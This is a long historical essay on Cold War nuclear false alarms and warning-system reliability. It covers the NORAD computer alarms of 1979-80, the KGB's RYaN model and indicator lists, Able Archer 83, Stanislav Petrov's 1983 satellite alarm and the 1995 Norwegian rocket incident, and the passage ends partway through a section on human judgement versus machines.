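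The alert continued after the officers had stopped believing the warning. Hart and Goldwater explain that the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically triggered other precautions. The Pacific Command's flying command post prepared for take-off and then took off, even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was wrong. According to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated, the president's flying command post also taxied into position, but the senior watch officer at the Pentagon told its crew to wait.

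Brzezinski may have come close to waking the president that night. Robert Gates, a former member of the White House staff, wrote in his memoirs that Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to strike back. A minute before he planned to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits the hour better, and Odom wrote that he had listened to that night's conference and found it "eerie". However, Gates blamed exercise tapes, so he may have mixed up the two incidents. If his account is broadly right, a senior adviser was ready to recommend retaliation based on numbers that duty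 officers had begun to doubt within minutes.

On 6 June NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, which reappeared at 3:38 p.m. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the screen in Maryland showed 2,020. Engineers had installed a program after the first alarm to stop such messages, but it did not work. SAC's crews started their engines again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the warning, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. Odom's White House note from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that the alarm did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference, although congressional auditors later listed it as one.

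The 46-cent chip was probably the cause, but Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests. Several laboratories examined the chip and ruled out tarnish on its pins as the reason. A panel of outside experts thought there was a high probability that the chip was responsible.

### What changed afterwards

After the November alarm, NORAD banned connecting the test computer to the live system without advance notice. It then built a separate test centre where engineers could test software without touching the live computers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, put the centre's cost at $16 million in its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

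The June alarms led to more changes:

- NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software until November 1980, although its officers lost some displays that they used for detailed assessment.
- Engineers added error-checking codes, and programs that compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.
- NORAD's staff got a screen showing what the other posts were receiving, and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out.
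- The line check no longer looked like an attack warning with zeros in it.
- The command posts kept a telephone line open so that officers could quickly identify a false display.
- SAC's duty officer had been under instructions to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

Replacing the chip would have fixed only this one fault, but the new screen and telephone line let people notice other kinds of errors, including ones engineers had not foreseen.

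Investigators disagreed about the deeper cause. Hart and Goldwater complained that the Air Force had to buy warning computers under the same slow rules as payroll computers, though they did not blame those rules for the alarms. GAO found nothing wrong with the rules. It attributed the alarms to faulty procedures and too few software checks, and the wider problems with 427M to fragmented management and unsuitable computers. The Joint Chiefs and the Air Force had made NORAD use standard military computers that were not designed for instant processing. According to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981), GAO had reported these problems in 1978, but the Air Force still accepted the system in September 1979, two months before the November alarm.

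GAO told Congress in 1985 that false warnings were still happening despite the fixes, and that NORAD's computers still processed data differently from those of other commands. Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures after 1980 had not triggered alerts, which suggests that the new checks helped people contain errors, if not prevent them.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

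Sociologists have argued about whether such a system can ever be safe. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, Charles Perrow argued that a system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its staff are. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, with little time to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because they too can interact with the rest of the system.

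Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where accidents were rarer than Perrow's theory might suggest. They credited backup systems, constant training, a strong commitment to safety, and a habit of letting the person who knows most take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory.

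Scott Sagan compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and concluded that Perrow's explained it better. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argued that the false alarms resulted from problems in the design of the command system, but officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person using the wrong tape. Sagan also thought that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

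The June alarms support Perrow in several ways. NORAD sent the line-check messages to make the system safer, but a broken chip turned them into false attack warnings. Engineers triggered the second alert while looking for the cause of the first. Sagan's worry about Soviet tests was also realistic, since the launches from the Kuril Islands had taken place less than three months earlier. If the chip had failed on the night of those launches, the satellites would have detected real missiles while the screens showed hundreds more. Officers could still have noticed that the numbers did not match, but they could not have dismissed the alarm on the grounds that the sensors had detected nothing.

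High-reliability theorists can reply that the backup systems and the staff did what they were supposed to. Officers could check NORAD's computers against direct sensor data, so they did not have to repeat the machine's mistake, as the deferential officer did in the earlier calculation. Hart and Goldwater took this view, writing that the country had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the false data correctly and a nuclear strike would have required many more decisions by senior leaders. In Perrow's terms, the system was tightly coupled for precautions, such as starting engines, but much more loosely coupled for launching weapons.

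That distinction is reassuring only if Soviet officers could recognise precautions as such. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Carter in a message that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the message as the start of a propaganda campaign. But when journalists asked whether Soviet duty officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction, a US defense official could not promise that they would not, and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

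The evidence on organisational learning is mixed. NORAD made substantial changes within months, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such organisations do not learn. Yet Air Force leaders had ignored earlier warnings, and officials disagreed about whether to involve outsiders. In the White House memo *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom argued that the Joint Chiefs and SAC should not review the problems alone, partly because critics would not believe them. Another White House memo, published by the Office of the Historian, opposed an outside study because it might start debates the administration could not win about weaknesses in the command system.

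La Porte objected that Sagan had exaggerated the disagreement. He said that he and his colleagues had described how some organisations avoid accidents, but had never promised that any could avoid them for ever. Both theories can also explain a near miss too easily, because one side can point to the error and the other to the recovery. They differ more clearly about how to respond to one. A follower of Perrow would remove the need for fast decisions, for example by giving up launch under attack, whereas a high-reliability theorist would put more effort into backup sensors and training.

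### Did false alarms make the crews careful or complacent?

Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were not rare and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me." Brown had a similar worry, telling Carter in June 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead people to ignore a real one.

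Officers held 147 conferences about possible threats between January 1979 and June 1980, and none of the threats was an attack. The crews' record therefore doesn't show whether they could tell a false alarm from a real attack, because an officer who called every alarm false without checking would have been right every time.

The officers' actions are better evidence, and they mostly suggest care. In November, NORAD's staff treated the attack as possibly real until they had compared it with the sensor data. In June, officers could give specific reasons for their doubts. But one of those reasons, that the numbers made no sense, worked only because the chip produced random numbers. The November data came from a scenario designed to look like an attack, so officers depended much more on the sensors. They were also sceptical from the start because, as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes, tension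 with Moscow was fairly low at the time. That scepticism was sensible, since low tension made a real attack less likely.

Research on alarms gives some support to both sides. In 1995 James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that most people responded to alarms at about the rate that the alarms were genuine. If warning officers behaved like that, they would eventually stop responding. Christopher Wickens and colleagues reported in 2009 that nearly half the collision alerts at several American air traffic control centres were false, but they found no sign that this led controllers to ignore more of the real ones. The controllers could see the aircraft on their own screens, much as warning officers could look at the direct sensor data. Unlike warning officers, they regularly dealt with genuine alerts.

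SAC's old rule protected against complacency, because crews had to start their engines whether or not the duty officer believed the warning. It also led to needless alerts on 3 June and 6 June. Under the new rule, false alerts would be rarer, but if an officer wrongly dismissed a real warning, the bombers would lose some of the few minutes they had to escape.

In a real attack with working sensors, the crews' habit of checking should have helped them, because the sensors would have shown the missiles. A bigger danger would be a real attack that began while officers were dealing with a computer fault. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have coped with this but did not claim to know. They noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided that the June data were false, and doubted that anyone could write a checklist for every situation.

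The 3 June incident lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than a Soviet land-based missile would have taken to arrive. SAC officers who had stopped trusting NORAD's computers could still have seen launches in the satellite data. But the northern radars that would confirm an attack by land-based missiles reported only to NORAD, so SAC would have received that confirmation through the same faulty equipment or by telephone.

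## The Soviet computer model for predicting a surprise attack

While American officers were dealing with computer faults at NORAD, Soviet intelligence officers were under orders to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear first strike. The KGB, the main Soviet security and intelligence service, led this effort, known as RYaN. The name abbreviates the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Some documents add the word for "surprise" and write VRYAN.

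People use the name both for a computer model that compared Soviet with American strength and for a programme in which officers abroad watched for signs of attack. Much more evidence survives about the programme than about the model. The fullest public account of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government declassified it in 2015 but blacked out many of the sources. The Board said it did not know what individual data the model contained, and it qualified much of its description with the word "reportedly".

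### How the model scored Soviet strength

The KGB developed the model in the 1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of military, economic and political power. KGB officials told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that they could no longer assess this balance without a computer, and the Politburo approved the idea.

About 200 KGB employees entered fresh data. The state planning committee gave them classified figures on the Soviet budget, workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. Economists and military experts from other parts of the government also helped. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the Board's figure of more than 40,000 weighted items. The program long predated modern generative AI, so specialists presumably chose the weights themselves, but neither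 the weights nor the full list of items is public. The designers reportedly used the factors they thought had decided the Second World War.

The program gave the United States a fixed value of 100 and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of it. The Board reported these levels:

| Soviet score (United States = 100) | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
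| 45 | The score reported for 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month. Some KGB officials had hoped that the score would rise as Soviet technology improved, but it fell. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board's next sentence mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score crossing that line, but censors blacked out its beginning, so readers cannot tell whether this was a plan or one person's opinion.

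A score of this kind doesn't show why the balance has changed. It would fall from 60 to 45 if American power grew by a third and Soviet power stayed the same, or if Soviet power shrank by a quarter and American power stayed the same.

The score also measured strength rather than intentions. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it became decisively stronger, so they treated a low score as a warning. The computer did not test this assumption, which was open to some doubt because the United States had held a much larger nuclear lead in the 1950s and had not attacked.

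### What Soviet leaders were afraid of

Soviet fear of a surprise attack predated the computer model. Many senior Soviet commanders had lived through Germany's surprise invasion in 1941, and they knew that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. According to the Board, none of their long-range bombers was ready for immediate take-off, and fewer than one in five missile submarines was normally at sea.

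Warning time was also short. Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' notice of American land-based missiles. New radars and satellites had raised this to about 30 minutes by 1983, but NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. By Soviet calculations, these would cut the warning for Moscow to about eight minutes. The calculation seems to have relied on an overestimate of the missile's range. Officials in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, put the range at 2,500 km, but it was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow.

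In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, who ran the KGB and would lead the Soviet Union from late 1982, told a large KGB conference that the new Reagan administration was preparing for war and might strike first. He sounded calmer in private. That July, according to the historian Simon Miles in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he told the head of the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one: "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them." Whatever Andropov believed, his officers heard the more alarming version, and the search for evidence of an attack became their top priority.

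### Choosing the signs of an attack

Andropov wanted instructions ready for KGB stations abroad by November 1981 and refused requests for more time. Some officers thought the rush had produced badly conceived instructions.

The best-known version is a cable that Moscow sent to the KGB's London station in February 1983. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who secretly worked for British intelligence, later published it with the historian Christopher Andrew. The cable set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. According to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War*, officers had to find out where British leaders might shelter, estimate how much blood was in blood banks, and watch the people who would make nuclear decisions and the heads of churches and banks. Gordievsky and Andrew reproduced only the first page in Russian, but East German records support the general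 picture.

One of those records is the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), a catalogue that the KGB shared with the Stasi. It covers five areas. The examples below come from the catalogue and Miles's summary of it.

| Area | Examples of signs |
|---|---|
| Political | An unusually full car park at the White House; former presidents arriving in Washington; officials suddenly leaving a reception together |
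| Military | Nuclear weapons leaving storage; cancelled leave; mass transport flights to Europe |
| Intelligence services | Western embassies destroying large numbers of documents |
| Civil defence | Major blood drives; spot checks on fallout shelters |
| Economic | Large transfers to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock |

Some of these signs were sensible, such as nuclear weapons leaving storage, which would worry any government. Others reflected Soviet habits more than American ones. Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA officer who wrote part of *Forecasting Nuclear War*, thinks the list included the slaughter of livestock because the Warsaw Pact itself would prepare for war that way.

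By 1986 the list had 292 signs, and the Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree. A list that long will produce alarms in peacetime. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 226 signs had a 2% chance of appearing for some innocent reason in any month, independently of the others. Officers would see four or five signs in an average peaceful month, and at least one in about 99 months out of 100.

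To interpret a sign, an analyst needs to know how much more often it appears before an attack than in ordinary times. If a blood drive were twice as likely in the month before an attack as in an ordinary month, seeing one would raise a 1-in-10,000 chance of attack to about 2 in 10,000. Although the model of Soviet strength reportedly had weights, Fischer found no evidence in the East German papers that either service had ranked the warning signs, given them numerical weights or decided how many together should count as a warning.

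Some KGB officers saw that tracking so many signs of an attack could mislead them. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, gave this warning on a visit to Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence. Shapkin also pointed out that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always ready to fire, so a real attack might produce few of the signs. He wanted to keep only those that an attacker could not avoid, but the final list, two years later, was still very long.

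### How the reports fed the fear

From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even when they had found nothing new. According to the Board, none of the political officers working on RYaN in London believed that an attack was close. The reports continued even though two of these officers complained to their chief that Moscow was wrong. The two thought the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

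In March 1984 the head of the London station told an officer to report a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The station had learned of it from a British newspaper, but sent the news to Moscow in a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". That same month a junior officer sent another urgent message after hearing a BBC report on cruise missiles. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because blood drives were on its list, and headquarters praised this report as especially interesting.

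KGB stations did not normally name their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow might not know that a cable repeated a newspaper story or that the cable's author doubted its contents. Alarming reports seemed to justify the original fear, so headquarters asked for more of them, in what Gordievsky called a vicious circle.

Most of the officers in London seem to have thought the system was foolish. They kept it going because their superiors expected reports, and the format of those reports hid their doubts. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, therefore does not explain what happened there. Testing only the software could not have revealed this fault in the reporting.

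It is less certain how much the circle frightened the leaders. Its best-documented examples date from March 1984, four months after the NATO exercise that it is often said to have turned into a crisis.

### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. In that year's script, Warsaw Pact forces invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes, limited at first and then all-out.

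The staff also tried out a new procedure for sending release orders and simulated a move from normal readiness through several stages of alert. KGB headquarters had told its stations that nuclear consultations within NATO would probably be part of the immediate preparations for an attack, and Soviet war planners had long assumed that NATO would use a large exercise to hide an attack. NATO's exercise therefore included several of the things that Soviet officers were watching for.

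The Board described an unusually strong Soviet reaction. Soviet aircraft made more than 36 intelligence flights. Commanders stopped other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. According to Gordievsky, on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations an urgent telegram that wrongly reported an alert at American bases and suggested that the countdown to a first strike might have begun.

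Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed that Warsaw Pact forces were on higher alert and decided against raising American forces' readiness in response. The Board thought the officers running the exercise had been right to do nothing, but that they had acted on instinct. Nobody had warned them that Soviet thinking might have changed.

The Board had little doubt that Soviet officials were genuinely worried, but it found it hard to judge how worried they were, partly because American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilisation. It criticised the official US estimates from 1984, which had flatly denied that Soviet leaders saw a real danger of war. It wanted analysts to list each plausible explanation for the Soviet talk of war, then estimate how likely it was and how much harm could come from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984, propaganda might have looked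 like the most likely explanation, but if the fear was real and Washington ignored it, an American exercise could have provoked an attack.

### Was there a real war scare?

Nate Jones, another contributor to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, has argued elsewhere that Soviet officials feared Able Archer might be an actual attack. According to the History News Network, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, acknowledged in *Pravda* on 19 November 1983 that it was hard to tell a NATO exercise from an attack, and a Soviet military journal repeated the point in February 1984. These statements show that the idea was current in Moscow, but both came after Able Archer, and Ustinov may have been trying to influence Western opinion.

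Miles argues that the danger is largely a myth, and that most accounts of it go back to Gordievsky. Nobody has found the telegram that Gordievsky remembered. Miles agrees with the historian Mark Kramer that the most likely explanation is that KGB agents passed on rumours about the exercise and Gordievsky misread them.

Miles relies mainly on Warsaw Pact archives and interviews with former Soviet officials. He found that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983. A month before the Able Archer exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, had told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYaN "have yet to be taken". East German officers knew the exercise script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. A Stasi spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. Czechoslovak military intelligence later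 wrote little more than a page about Able Archer.

The Politburo does not seem to have been alarmed either. At its first meeting after the exercise, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters, although it had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Miles adds that when a satellite warning of American missiles came in that September, senior officers readily accepted that it was false, which people expecting an attack might not have done.

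This evidence makes it very unlikely that the Politburo considered a pre-emptive strike. It is weaker evidence of what Soviet commanders thought, because East German and Czechoslovak officers may not have known their views, and most of the relevant Soviet files remain closed. Retired officials may also have wanted to play down any panic. Sergei Akhromeyev, a deputy chief of the Soviet General Staff at the time, said in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent, but the Board cited a report that he had called it imminent in 1984.

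The two sides also disagree about when the Soviet alert ended. Miles says it ended on 9 November, the day the exercise script moved on to nuclear weapons, and argues that the Soviets would have stayed on alert if they had feared a hidden strike. The Board wrote only that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November, when the exercise was over. Miles's argument is much weaker if the alert lasted until then.

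The military precautions do not settle the dispute, because forces can take precautions against something their commanders consider unlikely, as the American bomber crews did in June 1980. Some Soviet commanders may likewise have prepared their units while the political leaders paid little attention, which would explain both the helicopters carrying nuclear weapons and the Politburo's uneventful meeting. The precautions would still have been dangerous, since American officers could have mistaken them for preparations to attack.

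The KGB's monthly RYaN report *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987) described that year's Able Archer simply as a NATO staff exercise in moving from peace to war, so by then KGB officers could recognise it as an exercise. No such report from November 1983 has come to light.

### Did the model influence Soviet leaders?

The Board called the computer model a major factor in how Soviet leaders saw the danger of a surprise attack, but wrote that the model's influence on the Politburo "is not clear". It found no link between the model and Soviet military plans, and no evidence that the Politburo had prepared to act on a particular score.

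The case that the model strongly influenced Soviet leaders is therefore mostly inference. The Board reasoned that nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers and might have trusted a program designed to measure a confusing situation scientifically. Soviet military doctrine also favoured whichever side struck first, which would have made a low score more frightening. American analysts ran their own simulations to estimate what the model would have shown. They found that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required. The simulations suggest that Soviet leaders had reason to worry, but do not show what the Soviet program calculated or whether anyone believed it.

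Miles found a good deal of distrust of computers in the Soviet bloc. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, noted that American warning computers had mistaken flocks of geese for missiles, and thought Soviet leaders should be just as sceptical of their own systems. Wolf later called RYaN a burdensome waste of time. But most of this evidence concerns the computers meant to process warning signs. The model that scored Soviet strength may have been a separate program that was already running. Gordievsky described a large computer model of the balance of power, but he placed it in the Ministry of Defence rather than the KGB. If the monthly reports to the Politburo survive in Moscow, they could settle many of these questions.

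The timing of the one known score gives some reason to doubt that the model drove the fear. The reported 45 dates from 1984, but by the Board's account, urgency in the KGB was fading by the middle of that year. If leaders had followed the score closely, they should have become more afraid as it neared 40. The Board suggested several reasons why their fear eased instead. The attack they expected had not come, and a huge search had apparently found no firm evidence of one. Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff and one of the most outspoken pessimists, lost his post that autumn, and Ustinov died in December.

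RYaN itself kept growing. Wolf recorded in August 1984 that the KGB had set aside 300 posts for it, and the Stasi began systematic collection only in 1985. The monthly reports published by Schaefer and colleagues run until April 1989, when the Cold War was nearly over. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, dismissed the programme as "window dressing", describing regular reports that one country or another was not planning to drop nuclear bombs on the Soviet Union in the next few days.

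## Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellite alarm of 1983

While KGB officers were collecting signs that the United States might attack, Soviet satellites were watching for missile launches. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer that processed their data reported that five American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was in charge of the satellite control centre that night, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

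The incident stayed secret until the 1990s, when a retired Soviet general, Yuri Votintsev, mentioned it in his memoirs. Petrov had not kept a log, so most accounts depend on interviews he gave many years later, as Unal and colleagues acknowledge.

### How sunlight imitated a missile

The satellites were part of a system called Oko, an old Russian word for "eye". Each carried a telescope with an infrared sensor that detected the heat of a rocket motor. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains that the sensor could see a burning motor against space but not against the surface of the Earth. Engineers therefore put the satellites into elongated orbits from which they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a missile would have only space behind it once it had climbed high enough.

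A single satellite was in the right position for about six hours a day, so round-the-clock coverage required at least four satellites. Forden, Podvig and Postol wrote in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that nine were in orbit at the time of the alarm. Podvig later traced each satellite separately and counted seven in 1982 and nine only in 1987. This later count is probably more reliable.

The shallow angle was also meant to reduce glare. Sunlight reflected from the ground had to pass through a lot of air on its way to the satellite, and the air absorbed much of the infrared light. But on 26 September the angle made the glare worse. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite on watch, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun were in a straight line when the alarm went off. They think there were scattered clouds high above the base, where there was less air to absorb the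 light. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox they could act as mirrors, like a wet road under a low sun. As one cloud after another caught the sun, the computer counted more launches.

Forden and colleagues describe the idea that reflections off clouds caused the alarm as a guess. The next year, the Soviet Union stationed another satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the missile fields from a different direction, so a reflection could not cause a false detection on both satellites at once. This supports the guess but does not prove it, because the new satellite also filled gaps when others failed.

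Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not cope with the sun's reflections. The designers had known that sunlight was a problem and made the satellites' coverage overlap, partly so that glare would not blind all of them at once. They had protected the system less well against sunlight being mistaken for a missile.

### What Petrov knew about Oko

Petrov was a software engineer who worked on Oko. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning the system's software. He also took regular 12-hour shifts in the control centre, and on 26 September he was covering for a colleague who was ill. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who had met Petrov, wrote that Petrov had been debugging the main computer for several weeks before the alarm.

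Petrov had good reasons to distrust the satellite system, Oko. The military had put it into service in 1982, before it was fully ready. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The early satellites also carried explosives that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground. These explosives destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

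### The alarm and the telephone call

The computer first reported one missile, then four more over the next few minutes. It rated the reliability of the warning at 3, the highest level. In a Sun Journal interview, Petrov remembered shouting at his staff to sit down and get back to work while his legs felt like cotton.

The rating of 3 made Petrov more suspicious because he believed the computer should not have been able to reach that level under the conditions that night. An officer who knew only what the number meant would have had reason to believe the warning.

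Petrov then looked for other evidence. Unal and colleagues write that readings from other Oko satellites agreed with the first. This agreement should have counted for little, because the satellites used the same type of sensor and data-processing software. Operators could also look at pictures from smaller telescopes on the satellites, but poor weather prevented a visual check.

Several accounts add that the ground radars showed nothing, and Physics Today lists this among Petrov's reasons. It is a weak reason, because the radars could detect missiles only about 15 minutes before they landed, roughly halfway through their flight. According to press accounts, he decided within about five minutes, when even a real attack would not yet have appeared on the radars. They could only confirm his judgement later.

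Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed only five missiles, all from the same base. Soviet officers expected an American first strike to involve hundreds, and he could not see why anyone would start a war with so few. He also had a gut feeling that the Americans would not attack in this way. He later put the odds that the alarm had been real at "50/50".

Petrov telephoned his superiors and told them firmly that the alarm was false. Accounts differ about what they already knew. Nazir and Imtiaz write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that he reported a malfunction up the chain of command instead of an attack. But Petrov told the journalist David Hoffman that the launch warnings came in so quickly that the system automatically alerted the General Staff before he could judge them. Forden and colleagues consider this possible, because he remembered senior officers calling him for more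 information. If Petrov was right about the automatic alert, he could not have kept the alarm secret, and his contribution was to tell the General Staff not to believe it. Nobody has established whether he went through the data with them or gave them only his conclusion.

RFE/RL, a US government-funded broadcaster, reports that officials first praised Petrov and later reprimanded him over his paperwork. Petrov thought the investigators wanted a scapegoat. He told an interviewer in 2004 that decorating him would have meant blaming somebody else, above all the eminent scientists who had spent billions on the system.

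### How close was the Soviet Union to launching?

Even if Petrov had confirmed the attack, officers at any level above him could have rejected the warning. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted Andropov, then the Soviet leader. The radars would also have shown no missiles about ten minutes after Petrov made his decision. Nazir and Imtiaz's claim that retaliation "would have been almost certain" if he had confirmed the attack is therefore hard to defend.

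Soviet leaders may also not have planned to launch on a warning at all. The National Security Archive describes the Soviet Union as ready to do so, but *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) argues that this was never its main plan. The satellites could not detect launches from submarines, and the radars had gaps to the north and north-west. Soviet commanders expected hours or days of tension before any nuclear war, which would give them time to prepare their forces to survive an attack. They were also confident that enough weapons would survive a small strike for them to retaliate, so a warning of five missiles gave them little reason to launch immediately.

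In 2000, Podvig and two co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous". Two years later he wrote only that Oko had "almost generated a serious false alarm". His later view fits the evidence better, but he bases it on the system's design and on military doctrine, not on a record of what the General Staff thought that night. The alarm also came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and some officers may have felt that the period of tension had already begun. A false alarm was unlikely to cause a launch by itself, but it might have led commanders to put their forces on alert.

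### The same alarm in a calm year and a frightened one

How much an alarm should worry a government depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a warning system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any given night and would detect 99% of real attacks.

A calm government might put the chance of an attack that night at one in a million. In a billion such nights, there would be 1,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 990, and about a million false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean only about a 0.1% chance of attack.

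If the government instead has good reason to put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, a million such nights would again include 1,000 attacks and 990 correct alarms, but only 999 false ones. An alarm would then mean about a 50% chance of attack, with the same satellites and software.

In general, if *p* is the chance of attack before the alarm, *h* is the share of attacks that the system detects and *f* is the chance of a false alarm, the chance that an alarm is real is

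*p* × *h* / [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*].

A 1 in 1,000 chance of war per night is very high, since it adds up to about a 30% chance within a year. A government that wrongly believed it faced that risk, perhaps because its spies had been sending alarming reports, would make the same calculation and be misled by it.

The formula also shows how an officer like Petrov could help. He knew that Oko was less reliable than its designers thought, which means a higher *f*. He also noticed that the reported attack was strangely small. Suppose that only 1% of real attacks would begin with five or fewer missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. The table gives the chance of a real attack in each case.

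| What the officer takes into account | Calm government | Frightened government |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm alone | 0.1% | 50% |
| False alarms are ten times as common as the designers thought | 0.01% | 9% |
| The alarm shows only five missiles | 0.002% | 2% |
| Both | 0.0002% | 0.2% |

Petrov's argument that the alarm showed too few missiles for a real attack works only if an American first strike would have been large. Unal and colleagues think that Soviet officials could not completely rule out a limited strike. If the Americans had planned to begin with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, Petrov's reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

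### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

A later false alarm went higher up the chain of command, even though relations between Moscow and Washington were much better. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia could not immediately identify it. *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) notes that its height and range resembled those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the radar crew had not been told.

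The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides gave him the briefcase for authorizing a nuclear strike. According to NTI's *When Yeltsin Reached for the Nuclear Briefcase*, he did not believe the attack was real. Much about the incident is still uncertain because, as PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes, the Russian government has never officially disclosed the details. The Russian military said the command system had worked as it should and stopped the alarm in time. Most people elsewhere thought the incident showed the danger of keeping missiles ready for a fast launch.

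A study for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, emphasizes that satellites caused the error in 1983 but helped to reassure Russian leaders in 1995. Oko could show that no missiles were leaving their silos in the United States. This made a large attack less believable but did not explain the rocket, which seemed to the radar crew to have come from a submarine off Norway. Oko's older satellites could not detect a launch from there.

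In 1995, the radar correctly detected a real rocket, but the crew lacked information that officials elsewhere in the government already had. Even a sceptical expert on the radar's software would have found nothing wrong with it. The crew needed a better way of passing on messages from foreign governments.

The two cases also show that an alarm can reach a country's leaders even when the base rate of attack is low, though the low rate gives them grounds to doubt it. Yeltsin had little reason to expect an American attack in 1995, but Andropov had spent years warning of one and might have been harder to reassure.

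### Did a human correct a machine?

People who want to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons often cite Petrov. In the usual version, a machine made a mistake and a human corrected it. Nazir and Imtiaz, for example, describe human judgement as what kept a computer error from leading to a nuclear exchange. The software did classify the reflections as missiles, and Petrov did disagree with it, so this version is accurate, though incomplete.

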